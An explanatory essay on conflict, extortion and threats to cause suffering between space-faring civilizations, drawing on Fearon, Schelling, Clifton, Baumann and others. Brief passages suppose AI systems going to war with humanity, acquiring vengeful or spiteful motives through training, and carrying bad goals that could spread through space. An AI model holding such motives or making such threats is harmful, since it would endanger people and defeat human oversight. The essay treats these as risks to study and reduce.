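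**Shared conventions** help people choose among the many settlements that would beat war. In the opening example, an equal split and a 60–40 split could both seem fair, and negotiators may clash if each insists on a different one. Conventions can also keep a war limited. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of focal points, which are obvious stopping places such as a coastline or the rule against using nuclear weapons. In its example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back then makes sense only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

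Goldstein argues that AI systems and humans may lack such focal points because AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory. The two sides may also weigh evidence differently and have no earlier wars from which to judge their chances. Aliens could differ from us in the same ways, except that two expanding civilizations would both hold territory. The surface where their fronts first met would be easy for both to identify, so it might serve as a border, as a coastline does. Sandberg lists flat borders and nearly equal technology among the factors that could prevent war in space.

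**The lack of an outside enforcer** matters most when one side can wipe out the other. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but might each shoot the other in the back. A dead gunslinger can't retaliate, so neither can rely on the usual strategy of punishing a broken promise. If defence is strong, the victim of an attack survives and can retaliate, refuse further deals and warn its other neighbours. But having other neighbours can also make war more likely, because a civilization may fight over something small to show them that it doesn't give in.

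**Patience** makes a civilization safer to deal with when the balance of power is stable, because it has more future benefits to lose if the relationship breaks down. But patience also makes a gradual loss of power harder to accept, so a patient civilization may be more dangerous when the balance is shifting. Fearon's model of preventive war assumes that the rising side always demands as much as it can get. Suppose the rising side's chance of winning a war will increase once, from 0.4 to 0.5, and the declining side's losses from fighting would equal twice what the region yields in an age. The declining side accepts the decline if it values each age at 80% of the one before, but attacks at once if it values each age at 90%.

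**Trade** gives both sides more to lose from war. If each side in the opening example would also lose 15 units of trade in a war, the range of acceptable shares for A widens from 50–70 to 35–85. Hidden strength also becomes less dangerous, because B should make an offer that satisfies a strong A if it thinks the chance that A is strong is above 44%, instead of 67%. Sandberg expects civilizations to trade information or services rather than raw materials, which he thinks would cost more to transport than they are worth. But two civilizations that have both learned nearly everything may have little information left to sell, and a civilization that has already received what it wanted loses less by breaking off relations.

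**Unusual motives** can shrink the bargaining range. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, gives the example of spite. A spiteful side counts the other's losses as partial compensation for its own. In the opening example, if each side valued a unit lost by the other as much as a unit gained for itself, the range would shrink from 50–70 to a single point at 60. Clifton thinks it quite unlikely that a party's motives would be so extreme that it loses nothing by going to war, but milder versions make every other cause of conflict worse. Nobody knows how common such motives are among aliens.

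### Could they prove their intentions?

Advanced civilizations might have ways to build trust that human governments lack. Clifton suggests that AI systems could make copies of themselves that inspect each other and report back only what the two sides need to know to reach a deal. In 1904, such inspectors could have told Russia, without revealing Japan's plan of attack, that Japan had an even chance of winning. The two sides could also jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

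Proof can remove the problem of hidden strength if it is easy to provide. If A is strong, it loses nothing by proving this to B, so B can infer that A is weak if A offers no proof. B then offers 70 if A is strong and 30 if A is weak, and no war follows.

A civilization may be so complex that the only way to learn how willing it is to fight is to simulate what it would do, which could take a lot of computation. The other side may also be unable to check that the information it receives is genuine. Clifton's agenda gives the example of two robots that show each other their programs before each presses a button. Even if both robots are honest, neither can be sure that the program it sees controls the other's hand. Similarly, a civilization that receives a copy of a distant neighbour's decision-making system can't be sure that the system controls the neighbour's fleets, and the copy could be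 millions of years out of date when it arrives.

Better proof also doesn't prevent commitment races, because both sides may have to choose their commitments before they know what the other has chosen. Partial progress could even make matters worse by encouraging parties to issue more threats once others will believe them. Of the causes considered here, incompatible commitments therefore seem the most likely to still prevent settlements between mature civilizations, and the lack of shared conventions adds to the danger. In theory, some methods could make such clashes less harmful, but only if civilizations adopt them in time.

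These conclusions depend on models that often assume an equilibrium, in which each side correctly anticipates how the other will play. A 2026 post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page calls this assumption confused and recommends studying what the parties might reasonably believe about each other instead. The criticism is especially relevant to aliens, who would have no past dealings to learn from. Fearon also cautions that the strict theory leaves out ordinary errors of judgement. An opponent's refusal to back down should often make fully rational leaders less confident of military success, but he knew of no clear case in which it had.

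### Simulations of possible rivals

Because hidden information causes such large losses, a civilization has a reason to study its rivals before it meets them. In the example of the strong and weak A, B expects 40 units if A is equally likely to be either. If B knew which A it faced, it would make the right offer each time and expect 50. The knowledge is worth 10 units, a tenth of the whole region. If the region contained a thousand galaxies, B could use the resources of nearly a hundred of them on prediction and still be better off.

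This is the motive for the simulations of evolution mentioned earlier, in which animals might suffer. DiGiovanni adds that whoever runs them may leave the suffering in, either to keep them accurate or because removing it takes effort. Animals have lived on Earth for roughly 600 million years. If a single simulation reproduced a history like that in full and the simulated animals could feel, it could contain hundreds of millions of times as much suffering as Earth's wild animals experience in a year.

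A reliable forecast would need many such histories, because chance events may shape what a species comes to value. If some of the hard steps towards a technological civilization come after the first animals, most simulated worlds with animals would never produce one. The inhabitants of those worlds would suffer, and the simulators would learn nothing from them about how a rival bargains.

Nobody knows whether useful predictions would require so much detail. Much simpler models might be enough, because a mature civilization's behaviour may depend more on game theory and technology than on details such as which predators its distant ancestors faced. Simulators could also start with an early civilization and skip the evolution that led to it. And if civilizations can prove their intentions once they meet, they have less need to simulate each other afterwards, though this doesn't help a civilization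 that wants to choose its commitments before the meeting.

Peaceful ways of settling disputes could also cause suffering. Clifton's agenda describes an arrangement in which two countries use a trusted war simulation to decide who gets a territory, instead of fighting over it. If an accurate simulation required simulated soldiers or civilians who can feel, some of the suffering would move into the simulation. The two sides could avoid this by agreeing on the odds and holding a lottery.

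Better predictions might not bring peace. A civilization that expects its rivals to simulate it has a reason to make a harsh commitment early, so that they discover the commitment in their simulations and give way before the civilizations meet.

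## Threats to cause suffering as a means of extortion

A civilization could extort a neighbour by threatening to do something the neighbour dreads. A threat here is a commitment to harm another party unless it complies, where carrying out the harm does not itself benefit the threatener. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann calls such threats an important form of agential s-risk. The threatener may want only territory or resources, but a failed threat could lead to suffering on a vast scale.

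### Offers, force and deterrence

Offers and threats both take the form "if you do this, I will do that." Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, points out that someone who promises a reward loses something if the promise works, because the reward then falls due, while someone who makes a threat loses something only if it fails. A threatener whose targets always give in could therefore make the same threat many times and lose little.

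Some warnings of unwelcome consequences are not threats. A bank that warns it will repossess a house if the owner stops paying gains the house by doing so. A commenter on *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* notes that people who ignore such warnings will fare badly, because the bank would act the same way whether or not warnings ever changed anyone's behaviour.

Extortion differs from the use of force in ordinary war because it depends on the victim's decision to comply. In a 1969 essay that set the terms of the modern debate, the philosopher Robert Nozick limited coercion to proposals that work through the victim's choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most later writers followed Nozick, though some treat force and threats as one activity because police and prisons use both together. The difference is large between galaxies, because a threat can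 succeed by changing the target's mind, without an invading fleet having to overcome its defences.

Deterrence is much closer to extortion. In a 1959 lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) treats both as ways of influencing someone's choice through threats. A deterrent threat is meant to keep the target from doing something, such as attacking, and can stand for as long as necessary, while extortion is usually meant to make the target do something. Slantchev argues that a demand for action needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can stall forever. If the two sides are two million light years apart, the deadline must allow at least four million years for the demand to arrive and the answer to return.

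### Worse off than what?

A threat is a proposal to make the target worse off, but people disagree about the baseline for the comparison. "Your money or your life" is a robber's threat, but it could also describe a drug company's terms for a life-saving medicine. In Nozick's best-known example, an owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip a beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, but a threat if the baseline is how anyone ought to treat a person. When the two baselines conflict like this, Nozick would use whichever one the recipient prefers. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer uses what the recipient ought to have, which often means asking whether the proposal would violate the recipient's rights.

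Civilizations from different galaxies may have no shared view of rights. Suppose one runs simulations full of suffering animals for its own research, learns that a neighbour objects, and asks for payment to stop. By its own customs, it is offering a service. The neighbour may think that nobody is entitled to run such simulations and see a threat. The essay *extortion and trade negotiations* gives the Cuban missile crisis as an example of a similar dispute between humans. The Americans took a Cuba without nuclear missiles as the default, while the Soviets thought countries could station missiles with their allies, as the United States did in Turkey.

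The same essay describes extortion by comparing outcomes. The threatener does best if the target surrenders, but the target would have preferred no threat. Carrying out the threat is worse for the threatener than backing down or never making it. It also leaves the target worse off than if there had been no threat, which distinguishes extortion from hard bargaining, where each side threatens only to walk away.

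*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests one way to define the default: what a party would have done if it were simply pursuing its own goals. For the simulated animals, the default depends on whether they would exist if nobody would ever pay to end their suffering. If they would, refusing to pay prevents nothing, and paying improves their situation. But if the civilization created them in order to sell their release, a known refusal to pay could have prevented their suffering. Threateners therefore have a reason to disguise extortion as something they were already doing. A civilization that expects to meet compassionate neighbours could start the simulations long before contact and claim they are for research.

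### How an indifferent civilization can use suffering

The threatener first learns what the target cares about, perhaps by studying its messages, observing how it uses its resources, or simulating it. The threatener then commits itself to causing harm if the target refuses its demand, and announces the demand. If the target refuses rather than complies, the threatener either carries out the harm or backs down.

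The threatener doesn't have to care about suffering. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), part of an essay series on improving the long-term future, describes a case in which Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources. If she carries out the threat, she loses only the resources needed to do so. Likewise, a civilization indifferent to suffering could regard minds in agony as just another computation that uses energy and matter.

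A threat to cause suffering has force because the target cares about suffering. If a civilization valued only crystals, an extortionist would threaten to smash its crystals, which would cause no suffering. Compassionate civilizations could try to hide their values, which *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists among the things that affect whether extortion works. But a civilization that spends millions of years protecting animals and digital minds reveals what it values, and if it stops protecting them to keep its values secret, it gives up much of what it wanted.

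In the following invented example, the threatener demands 10 units and gains whatever the target pays.

| What happens | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| The target pays | +10 | −10 |
| The target refuses and the threatener backs down | 0 | 0 |
| The target refuses and the threatener carries out the harm | −1 | −100 |

If the target thinks there is a probability p that refusal leads to harm, refusing costs it 100p on average. It does better by paying whenever p is above 10%. The threatener doesn't know who will pay. If a share q of targets pay and it always carries out the harm against the others, it gains on average when

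$$10q - (1-q) > 0$$

which means that more than one target in eleven has to pay.

Suppose 80% of targets pay. On average, the threatener gains 7.8 units per threat, and targets lose 28, with 8 in payments and 20 in harm. This is a great success for the threatener, yet a fifth of its threats still end in suffering because it has to carry out the threat against everyone who refuses.

### Making the threat believable

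In a single encounter between two parties who know each other's payoffs, this threat shouldn't work. Once the target has refused, the threatener would lose 1 unit and gain nothing by carrying out the harm. A target that knows this refuses, and a threatener that foresees the refusal has no reason to make the threat. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) derives this result for any threat that the threatener would lose by carrying out, and then shows that hidden information changes the result.

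Suppose some threateners would gain by going through with the harm, perhaps because it would make others fear them, and the target can't tell which kind it faces. It then gives in if

$$R < P \cdot T$$

where R is the demand, T is the harm and P is the probability that the threatener is one of those who would gain. If P is 20% in the example, refusing costs the target 20 on average, so it pays. If P is 5%, refusing costs only 5. The target refuses, and one threat in twenty ends in harm.

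A target that estimates P correctly gives in whenever the expected harm exceeds the demand. The average harm of 20 in the earlier case can therefore arise only if targets misjudge the threatener or refuse for some other reason, such as a fixed policy.

Ellsberg lists four ways to make an implausible threat believable. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it would lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. It might also actually be irrational, as Ellsberg says of Hitler. *Factors of extortion scenarios* adds that a threatener can inflict part of the harm in advance. None of these techniques requires the harm to hurt the target more than the threatener, and Slantchev rejects the common belief that a threat is credible only if it would. Extortion is more profitable when the threatener loses little by inflicting the harm,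 but it still has to show that it will accept even a small loss for nothing in return.

The surest way to commit to retaliating is to build a machine that does it without further orders. Slantchev describes how the United States kept part of its bomber force in the air during the Cold War. In a crisis, the planes set off automatically for their targets, so a lost recall message could have started a war. Under the fail-safe rule, they instead waited outside Soviet territory and turned back unless they received an explicit order to attack.

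A machine that creates suffering unless it receives confirmation that the target has met the demand would be dangerous because it could go off by mistake. If the chance of this were one in a million each year, the chance of at least one mistake during a four-million-year exchange of messages would be 98%. A sensible threatener might prefer a machine that acts only when ordered, but then the target could hope that the order would never be given.

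### Threats on the threatener's own territory

If defence is as strong as Millidge's analysis of a war between galaxies implies, a civilization can't easily seize its neighbour's worlds, but it can create suffering minds on its own worlds. The target's defences can't prevent this because no weapon has to cross the border, and the threatener's defences keep the target from rescuing the victims. Defence dominance could even make extortion more tempting, because conquest would be a harder way to gain territory. This argument is an inference from Millidge's analysis and Forethought's example of the animals, and neither source makes it.

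Distance also protects the target by making the threat harder to believe. From another galaxy, the target might see only waste heat, which doesn't show whether a computer is running suffering minds or doing unrelated calculations. The threatener could transmit recordings, but it could also fake them. If the target can't tell the difference, the threatener might as well fake the suffering rather than cause it, and a target that realises this has less reason to give in.

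A threatener facing such doubts has a reason to make the harm easier to verify. It could let the target's probes watch, or admit the kind of inspection program that Clifton suggests AI systems might use to build trust.

Payment is difficult too, because raw materials and information may be worth as little to the threatener as they are in ordinary trade between galaxies. Giving up territory seems simplest: the target withdraws from some border galaxies and the threatener moves in. The target could also stay where it is and use its resources as the threatener wishes, but the threatener would have to check the target's work from afar. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that threats become less attractive if the target can pretend to comply while sabotaging the result.

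Suppose the demand crosses two million light years and the target starts to withdraw as soon as it arrives. The threatener sees the withdrawal four million years after sending the demand, and the target waits another two million years to see whether the threatener has kept its word. If the threatener began the harm when it sent the demand, to prove it was serious, the victims suffer for four million years even though the target gave in immediately. If the two settlements were 10 light years apart, the victims would suffer for 20 years.

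Extortion therefore looks most practical near a border between civilizations, where messages arrive quickly and the threatened side can hand over nearby territory to meet a demand. The harm could still be enormous, because the threatening civilization can place its victims anywhere in the space it holds.

### The case for refusing

A threatener that knows its target will never give in has nothing to gain from a threat. Refusing can make sense even if the harm is much worse than the demand, because giving in once invites more demands. The threatener still has the machinery to carry out its threat, and other neighbours may learn that the target gives in. In the worked example, a target that meets the demand eleven times loses 110 units, more than it would have lost from the harm.

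Governments face the same problem with kidnappers. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, terrorists threaten to kill an American journalist unless the US government pays $1 million. The government may value her life at far more than that but still have good reason to refuse, since the money would strengthen the group and encourage others to take hostages. The major Western powers signed a G8 commitment not to pay such ransoms, but according to the same source only the United States and Britain honor it. Alien civilizations might find it just as hard to keep refusing when the victims are real and the demand is small.

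*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* proposes a less rigid policy, in which the target sometimes gives in, but rarely enough that the threatener doesn't gain by making threats. The idea comes from a game in which one player proposes how to divide 12 units and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. If the proposer asks for 7 units, the other player should accept with a probability slightly below 6/7. On average, the proposer then gets slightly less than the 6 units a fair offer would bring, but the two still usually reach a deal.

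By the same reasoning, the target in the extortion example can give in slightly less than one time in eleven. This is barely different from always refusing, because the threatener loses so little by carrying out the threat. If the threatener lost 10 units instead of 1, the target could give in almost half the time without making threats profitable.

Suppose a threatener gains 10 units from each target that gives in and carries out the harm against each target that refuses, losing c units each time, including any punishment that follows. To break even, it needs a share c/(c + 10) of targets to give in. This share rises with c, so anything that increases the threatener's losses from carrying out the harm helps deter threats.

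| Total cost to the threatener | Share of targets that must pay |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 50 | 83% |
| 100 | 91% |

With 80% of targets paying, punishment that raised the cost to 50 would turn a very profitable threat into a losing one. The target could impose this punishment. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a case in which Alice can destroy all of Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself, while Bob can destroy $2,000 of Alice's money at a cost of $1,000 to himself. If Bob is certain to respond, destroying his money costs Alice $2,500 instead of $500. But responding also raises Bob's losses to $11,000, and a counterthreat between civilizations could create more suffering.

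Third parties can punish extortion more safely by refusing to trade or make treaties with the threatener. A civilization that expects to have the same dozen neighbours for billions of years has a lot to lose from a bad reputation. However, carrying out threats could also improve the threatener's reputation, as it does for mafia members who gain respect this way. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests, with considerable uncertainty, that the effect would be bad for the threatener in most cases.

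Onlookers who don't care about suffering might still object to extortion itself, because it makes the average party worse off and they could be the next target. Unlike an objection to the particular harm, this general objection would protect even a civilization whose values nobody else shares. However, each onlooker would rather leave the punishing to others, and one that is confident it will always be the threatener has no reason to join in. Forethought also doubts that a legal system that reliably prevented such threats would be stable and acceptable to all sides.

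A civilization spread over thousands of galaxies might be hard to extort because it has no central government. If a threatener demands payment from every galaxy, the inhabitants of each may hope that the others will pay, and may fear that the harm will happen even if they pay, because others refuse. *Factors of extortion scenarios* raises this possibility for groups that share the same values, but leaves open whether splitting up would help. A threatener might instead target the members one at a time.

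### When refusal meets a binding threat

A policy of refusal can fail because the threatener can adopt an equally stubborn policy. A commenter from the Center on Long-Term Risk makes this objection to *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*. Targets want to refuse whatever the threatener does, so that there is no reason to threaten them, but threateners also want to carry out their threats regardless of the response, so that targets have no reason to refuse. If both commit before learning what the other has done, as in a commitment race, the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat. In the example, the target then loses 100 units and the threatener loses 1.

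The threatener will be deterred only if it believes that the chance of refusal is above 91%, and a policy of refusal can't affect that belief if the threatener hasn't heard about it. Slantchev mentions the doomsday device in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which the Soviets build to deter an attack without telling the Americans about it. Between distant galaxies, slow signals could leave a threatener unaware of a policy even if nobody keeps it secret.

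Better information may not favour the target either. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two parties that can read each other's programs and simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might give up because it foresees a refusal, but the target might equally give in because it foresees that the threatener will carry out the threat. If only one side can predict the other, the worse predictor may have the advantage, because it can commit itself to a course of action and rely on the better predictor to notice.

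A threatener could also make itself look incapable of responding to refusals, for example by sending a machine with no authority to negotiate. Commenters on *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* compare this to a boulder rolling towards a car. A driver should swerve to avoid an ordinary boulder, since refusing to swerve doesn't make future boulders less likely. One reply is that smart agents wouldn't swerve if someone had rolled the boulder to make them swerve. That rule works only if the driver can tell the two kinds of boulder apart, and a civilization that finds an ancient alien machine making demands may not know why its builders made it.

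So a target that refuses every demand can still suffer losses. Suppose a known policy of refusal deters most potential threateners, but 5% carry out their threats anyway because they misjudge the policy or have already committed themselves. The target then loses an average of 5 units per potential threatener, compared with 10 if it always gave in. If more than 10% carry out their threats, the target loses more by refusing than by giving in, unless giving in attracts many new threats. The choice is even harder for someone who cares only about suffering. Always giving in to a threatener that keeps its word would prevent all the harm it threatens, but would also supply resources to a civilization that lives by extortion and encourage others to copy it.

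The post predicts that smart agents will avoid this trap, that aliens and AI systems will usually coordinate, and that commitment races will almost never happen. The commenter accepts that some factors favour the targets, such as the chance that they will cooperate with one another, but thinks other factors favour the threateners. Neither side has shown how advanced civilizations would resolve the conflict. A different commenter, who had raised the boulder problem, asked whether the author could state the underlying decision theory precisely enough to derive the promised results, and another reader recalled hearing that this was still an open problem.

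Forethought argues that if bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, or take far fewer resources to produce, most of the future's value could be lost even if civilizations devote only a small fraction of their resources to carrying out threats. For example, if a unit of resources could create either 1 unit of value or 100 units of harm, a civilization that used 1% of its resources for harm would cancel out all the good it did with the other 99%. Compassionate civilizations could also lose most of their resources without anyone carrying out a threat, if they keep giving in to threats and are unwilling to threaten others in return.

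### Spite and retribution

A threatener in the strict sense would rather not carry out the harm. But a spiteful civilization values the other side's losses, and a retributive one wants those it considers wrongdoers to suffer. Even a weak motive of either kind can change the worked example. If the threatener values each unit the target loses at just 2% of a unit of its own, it gains 2 units from the target's loss of 100 and gives up 1 to cause it, so it would rather carry out the harm.

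A civilization with constant spite of this kind would gain from the harm even if it had made no demand, so it is no longer making a threat as defined here, and refusing to pay can't remove its motive. Payment might still persuade it to stop, since 10 units are worth more to it than the net gain of 1 from the harm. Like Nozick's slave, the target would be complying to stop a cruelty that would otherwise continue.

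A retributive civilization, by contrast, wants to punish only those who refuse its demands, and it will gladly carry out its threats against them. Its threats are therefore believable even without a machine to enforce them automatically. In Baumann's game, it is one of the threateners that gain by doing the harm they threatened.

DiGiovanni notes that many people think wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation requires, and that hostility towards outsiders can strengthen this feeling. Such attitudes appear throughout human history, so further progress may not remove them. AI systems could acquire similar motives if their training happened to reward a willingness to harm others, or if they imitated vengeful behaviour in human data. Sadism seems to be a rarer motive than retribution, but DiGiovanni points out that people with sadistic traits also tend to be manipulative,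 which may help them gain power.

Retribution becomes especially dangerous when the two sides disagree about the baseline. Suppose one civilization believes a border galaxy is rightfully its own and demands that its neighbour leave. The neighbour believes the galaxy belongs to whoever settled it first, so it sees the demand as extortion and refuses on principle. The first civilization sees that refusal as theft, and sees the suffering it inflicts in response as just punishment. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers retaliatory threats about as worrying as extortion, and warns that general disapproval of extortion may not extend to them. Onlookers who would have punished an extortionist might therefore do nothing, or even take the punisher's side.

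## What other civilizations may value and what that means for expanding

A civilization that is indifferent to suffering can use it for extortion, and a vengeful one may inflict it gladly. The danger of meeting an expanding civilization therefore depends partly on what such civilizations tend to value. Nobody has observed one, but all of them chose to spread and succeeded. If some values make spreading easier, they should be more common among civilizations that expand than among civilizations in general.

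### Does expansion select against compassion?

Jim Buhler, who has written a series of essays on this question, argues that concern for suffering is a disadvantage in a race to colonize space. He compares two groups that both want to fill the galaxies with happy lives. One also wants to prevent suffering, and the other is indifferent to it. The compassionate group expects that expanding at full speed would cause some suffering, so it has a reason to slow down, look for safer methods or stay at home, while the indifferent group can leave at once.

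Buhler calls the ratio x/10 the disvalue penalty and expects groups with a high penalty to end up with less space. This could happen between civilizations or between factions within one. A compassionate faction might join an expansion led by others to make it more careful, but Buhler expects the others to push out anyone who slows the project down.

The researcher Carl Shulman had already argued in 2012 that a patient civilization can avoid this kind of handicap. He imagined Eudaimonians, who want to create happy lives, racing against Locusts, who only want to spread. The Eudaimonians can behave exactly like Locusts until they reach the most distant galaxies, and only then start creating happy lives. Instructions to do this might add a billionth to the data each probe carries and slow the probe by a trillionth. After 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light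 year behind, much less than the distance between neighbouring stars.

Shulman's argument depends on the reachable universe being limited in size, since even a tiny difference in speed would become decisive over an unlimited distance. It also requires the instructions to survive billions of years of copying. Shulman thinks they could, because computers can compare copies and correct errors far better than animals can prevent mutations.

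Buhler accepts that a civilization can postpone creating happy lives, but doesn't accept that it can postpone preventing suffering. The software that runs the expansion might suffer, or might simulate beings that do. Plans for avoiding war have to be ready before the civilization first meets another. A small error in instructions for creating happy minds could produce miserable ones, so a compassionate civilization would want to check those instructions before launch. People who worry about suffering also tend to doubt that anyone should colonize space.

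We can estimate how much territory a civilization would lose through such caution. Suppose it has neighbours a billion light years away on every side, and all of them start at the same time and expand at nearly the speed of light.

| What the cautious civilization does | Territory it loses, roughly |
|---|---|
| Travels a trillionth slower | almost none |
| Waits a million years before launching | 0.3% |
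| Travels 1% slower | 1.5% |
| Travels 10% slower | 15% |

Competition therefore selects against caution only weakly among distant civilizations, but much more strongly among factions that leave from the same planet. A faction that travels 1% slower than its rival is 10 million light years behind by the time the rival has travelled a billion light years, and it finds nearly every distant galaxy occupied. Whether an expander is compassionate may depend less on competition with aliens than on whether anyone on the home planet could stop the most reckless faction from launching first.

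Staying at home reduces compassionate civilizations' share of occupied space more than travelling slowly does. Suppose half of all civilizations are compassionate, and a quarter of those expand, compared with three quarters of the rest. Then 25% of expanders are compassionate. If travelling slowly also leaves compassionate expanders with 15% less territory each than the others, their share of occupied space falls from 25% to about 22%.

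Buhler thinks it is almost trivially true that this selection exists, but is deeply uncertain how strong it is. One reader pointed out an exception. A civilization that wanted above all to end suffering might trigger vacuum decay, if that is possible, which would also end its rivals' expansion. Buhler adds that if the selection is strong, people today have a special reason to work on preventing suffering, because whoever eventually controls the galaxies will probably neglect that work.

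### What happens if humans stay at home

The same selection applies to humanity, and some people who focus on suffering expect human expansion to do more harm than good. Tomasik estimates a roughly 70% chance that colonization by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduces. This estimate excludes happiness and any compromises between people with different values. DiGiovanni points out that even unlikely mistakes would matter. A one-in-a-million chance that humans spread wildlife, or simulations of it, on the scale of a million Earths would involve as much expected suffering as all the wildlife on Earth.

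But if humans don't expand, others might. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider what would follow if humanity died out. Another species on Earth could develop technology in the hundreds of millions of years the planet has left, or aliens could settle the galaxies humans would have reached. They expect either outcome to be worse than human expansion, because what people would value after long reflection probably depends partly on human culture and human brains. Several readers of an early draft disagreed. They expected that their own values after reflection wouldn't depend on anything specifically human.

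A simple model shows how much depends on what the aliens care about. Let V and D be the amounts of value and disvalue that human expansion would create. Aliens create a times as much of the two combined, and their ratio of value to disvalue is r times the human one, where a and r both lie between 0 and 1. The net value of alien expansion is then

$$a(V+D)\,\frac{rV/D-1}{rV/D+1}$$

Suppose someone thinks human expansion would create 40 units of value and 60 of disvalue, a net loss of 20, and sets r at one half. The net loss from alien expansion would then be 50 if the aliens create as much of what matters as humans would (a = 1), 25 if they create half as much, and 10 if they create a fifth as much. Aliens that cover their galaxies with unfeeling machinery could therefore be less harmful than humans, even if hardly any of what they do is good.

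DiGiovanni replies with a condition for people who think human expansion is bad in itself. Let p be the chance that others colonize the same space if humans don't, and let x be how many times worse their expansion would be. If the harm from human expansion is 1, the expected harm without it is px. Human expansion is the lesser evil only if

$$x > \frac{1}{p}$$

If p is 0.5, human expansion is the lesser evil only if the others are more than twice as bad. If p is 0.1, they have to be more than ten times as bad. In the example above, x is 2.5, 1.25 or 0.5, depending on how much suffering the aliens create. Human expansion is therefore the lesser evil only when x is 2.5 if p is 0.5, and in none of the three cases if p is 0.1.

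Even this condition favors human expansion too much, because latecomers can't reach as much space. The affectable universe loses about three of its 20 billion galaxies a year, so a species that starts expanding from Earth 100 million years later than humans would have can reach about 1.5% fewer galaxies, and a delay of a billion years reduces the number by roughly 15%. If x measures the harm per galaxy and latecomers can reach a share s of the galaxies humans could have reached, the condition becomes x > 1/(ps).

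| Chance that others colonize | They reach all of the space | They reach 85% | They reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | x above 2 | x above 2.4 | x above 4 |
| 0.1 | x above 10 | x above 11.8 | x above 20 |

DiGiovanni doubts that the evidence robustly supports even the uncorrected condition. Humans have extended moral concern from their own tribes to strangers and, to some extent, to animals. But they have committed genocide, built factory farms and shown more planned aggression than other primates. Cooperation may lead any social species to impartial concern for others, or such concern may be an accident of particular human cultures.

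*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes Tomasik as suggesting that a civilization descended from bonobos might be more compassionate than ours, and one descended from chimpanzees or killer whales much less so. Tomasik thinks a random species would probably be less compassionate than humans, because humans value compassion a great deal and other species probably value something else more. Simon Knutsson suggested to him that any species able to colonize space must have learned to cooperate. Tomasik answered that authoritarian rule, or strong loyalty limited to the group, could also hold an expanding civilization together.

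None of this suggests that aliens would be ten times as bad, and Buhler's argument suggests that x is closer to 1. If expansion selects against concern for suffering everywhere, human and alien expanders should end up treating suffering similarly. If x is exactly 1, human expansion can't be the lesser evil unless others are certain to take all the space.

DiGiovanni does not conclude that anyone should try to cause human extinction. Such attempts would discredit the cause of reducing suffering, violate the cooperation that people with different values owe each other, and risk catastrophes that leave survivors in a crueller world. DiGiovanni recommends improving the future rather than changing the likelihood of extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz partly agree, since they count greater cooperation and fewer global catastrophes among the main benefits of work to prevent extinction, even for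 people who focus on suffering.

### How much would others take over?

Aliens also matter to people who think human expansion would be good, because they make humanity's extinction a smaller loss. In a 2025 series of posts that begins with *Longtermist implications*, Maxime Riché estimates that other civilizations would recover at least 84% of the resources that humanity would otherwise have used.

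Riché gets this figure by measuring areas on a graph from Cook's simulations. Finnveden's model gives a more conservative 64%. Some stars would burn out before later civilizations reached them, and a rough allowance for this lowers the 84% to 79%. But the estimate ignores the chance that another species from Earth would expand in humanity's place, and including this could raise it considerably.

The 84% also depends on a disputed theory of how to make decisions. Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by its effects, while evidential decision theory evaluates it by what we should expect to happen given that we take it. In a large enough universe, there may be exact copies of us on other planets who will make the same choice, so evidential decision theory also counts the results of their choices. Most of these copies live in universes where civilizations are common. In those universes,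 if a civilization fails to expand, its neighbours soon take the space it would have taken.

Riché assumes the weakest version, in which only exact copies count. Without the copies, he gives only upper limits: 50% using Cook's results and 1% using Finnveden's. Most of the difference between 1% and 84% therefore comes from the choice of model and decision theory, and astronomical observations can't settle which decision theory is right.

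Riché's percentages can be substituted for ps in DiGiovanni's condition, although neither of them does this. At 84%, human expansion is the lesser evil if aliens would be more than 1.2 times as bad as humans, and at 64% if they would be more than 1.6 times as bad. For someone who rejects the argument from copies, aliens would have to be at least twice as bad with Cook's limit, and at least a hundred times as bad with Finnveden's.

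### Do civilizations produce similar value?

Riché's other main hypothesis is that a civilization from Earth would produce about as much value from each unit of resources as other expanding civilizations. If both this and the 84% figure are right, preventing human extinction is worth only 16% as much as it would be in an otherwise empty universe. Working on how well humanity's descendants will use their resources would then make more sense than working on whether they will exist. *Longtermist implications* gives the example of training early AI systems not to want to colonize space, so that a system with bad goals would be less likely to spread them. People could remove this preference later if the system proved willing to accept correction.

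The main argument for similarity is that we know almost nothing about how a species' starting point affects what its descendants do billions of years later, so Riché assumes that humanity is typical until there is evidence that it isn't. He adds that competition at successive stages reduces the variety, because most space will go to descendants of the kind of life that develops fastest, on the kind of planet that suits it best, and eventually to whatever the few individuals with the most influence over powerful AI systems have chosen. Natural selection may also produce cooperation, reciprocity and something like pain in many places. But Riché only lists reasons to expect similarity and doesn't review the arguments against it.

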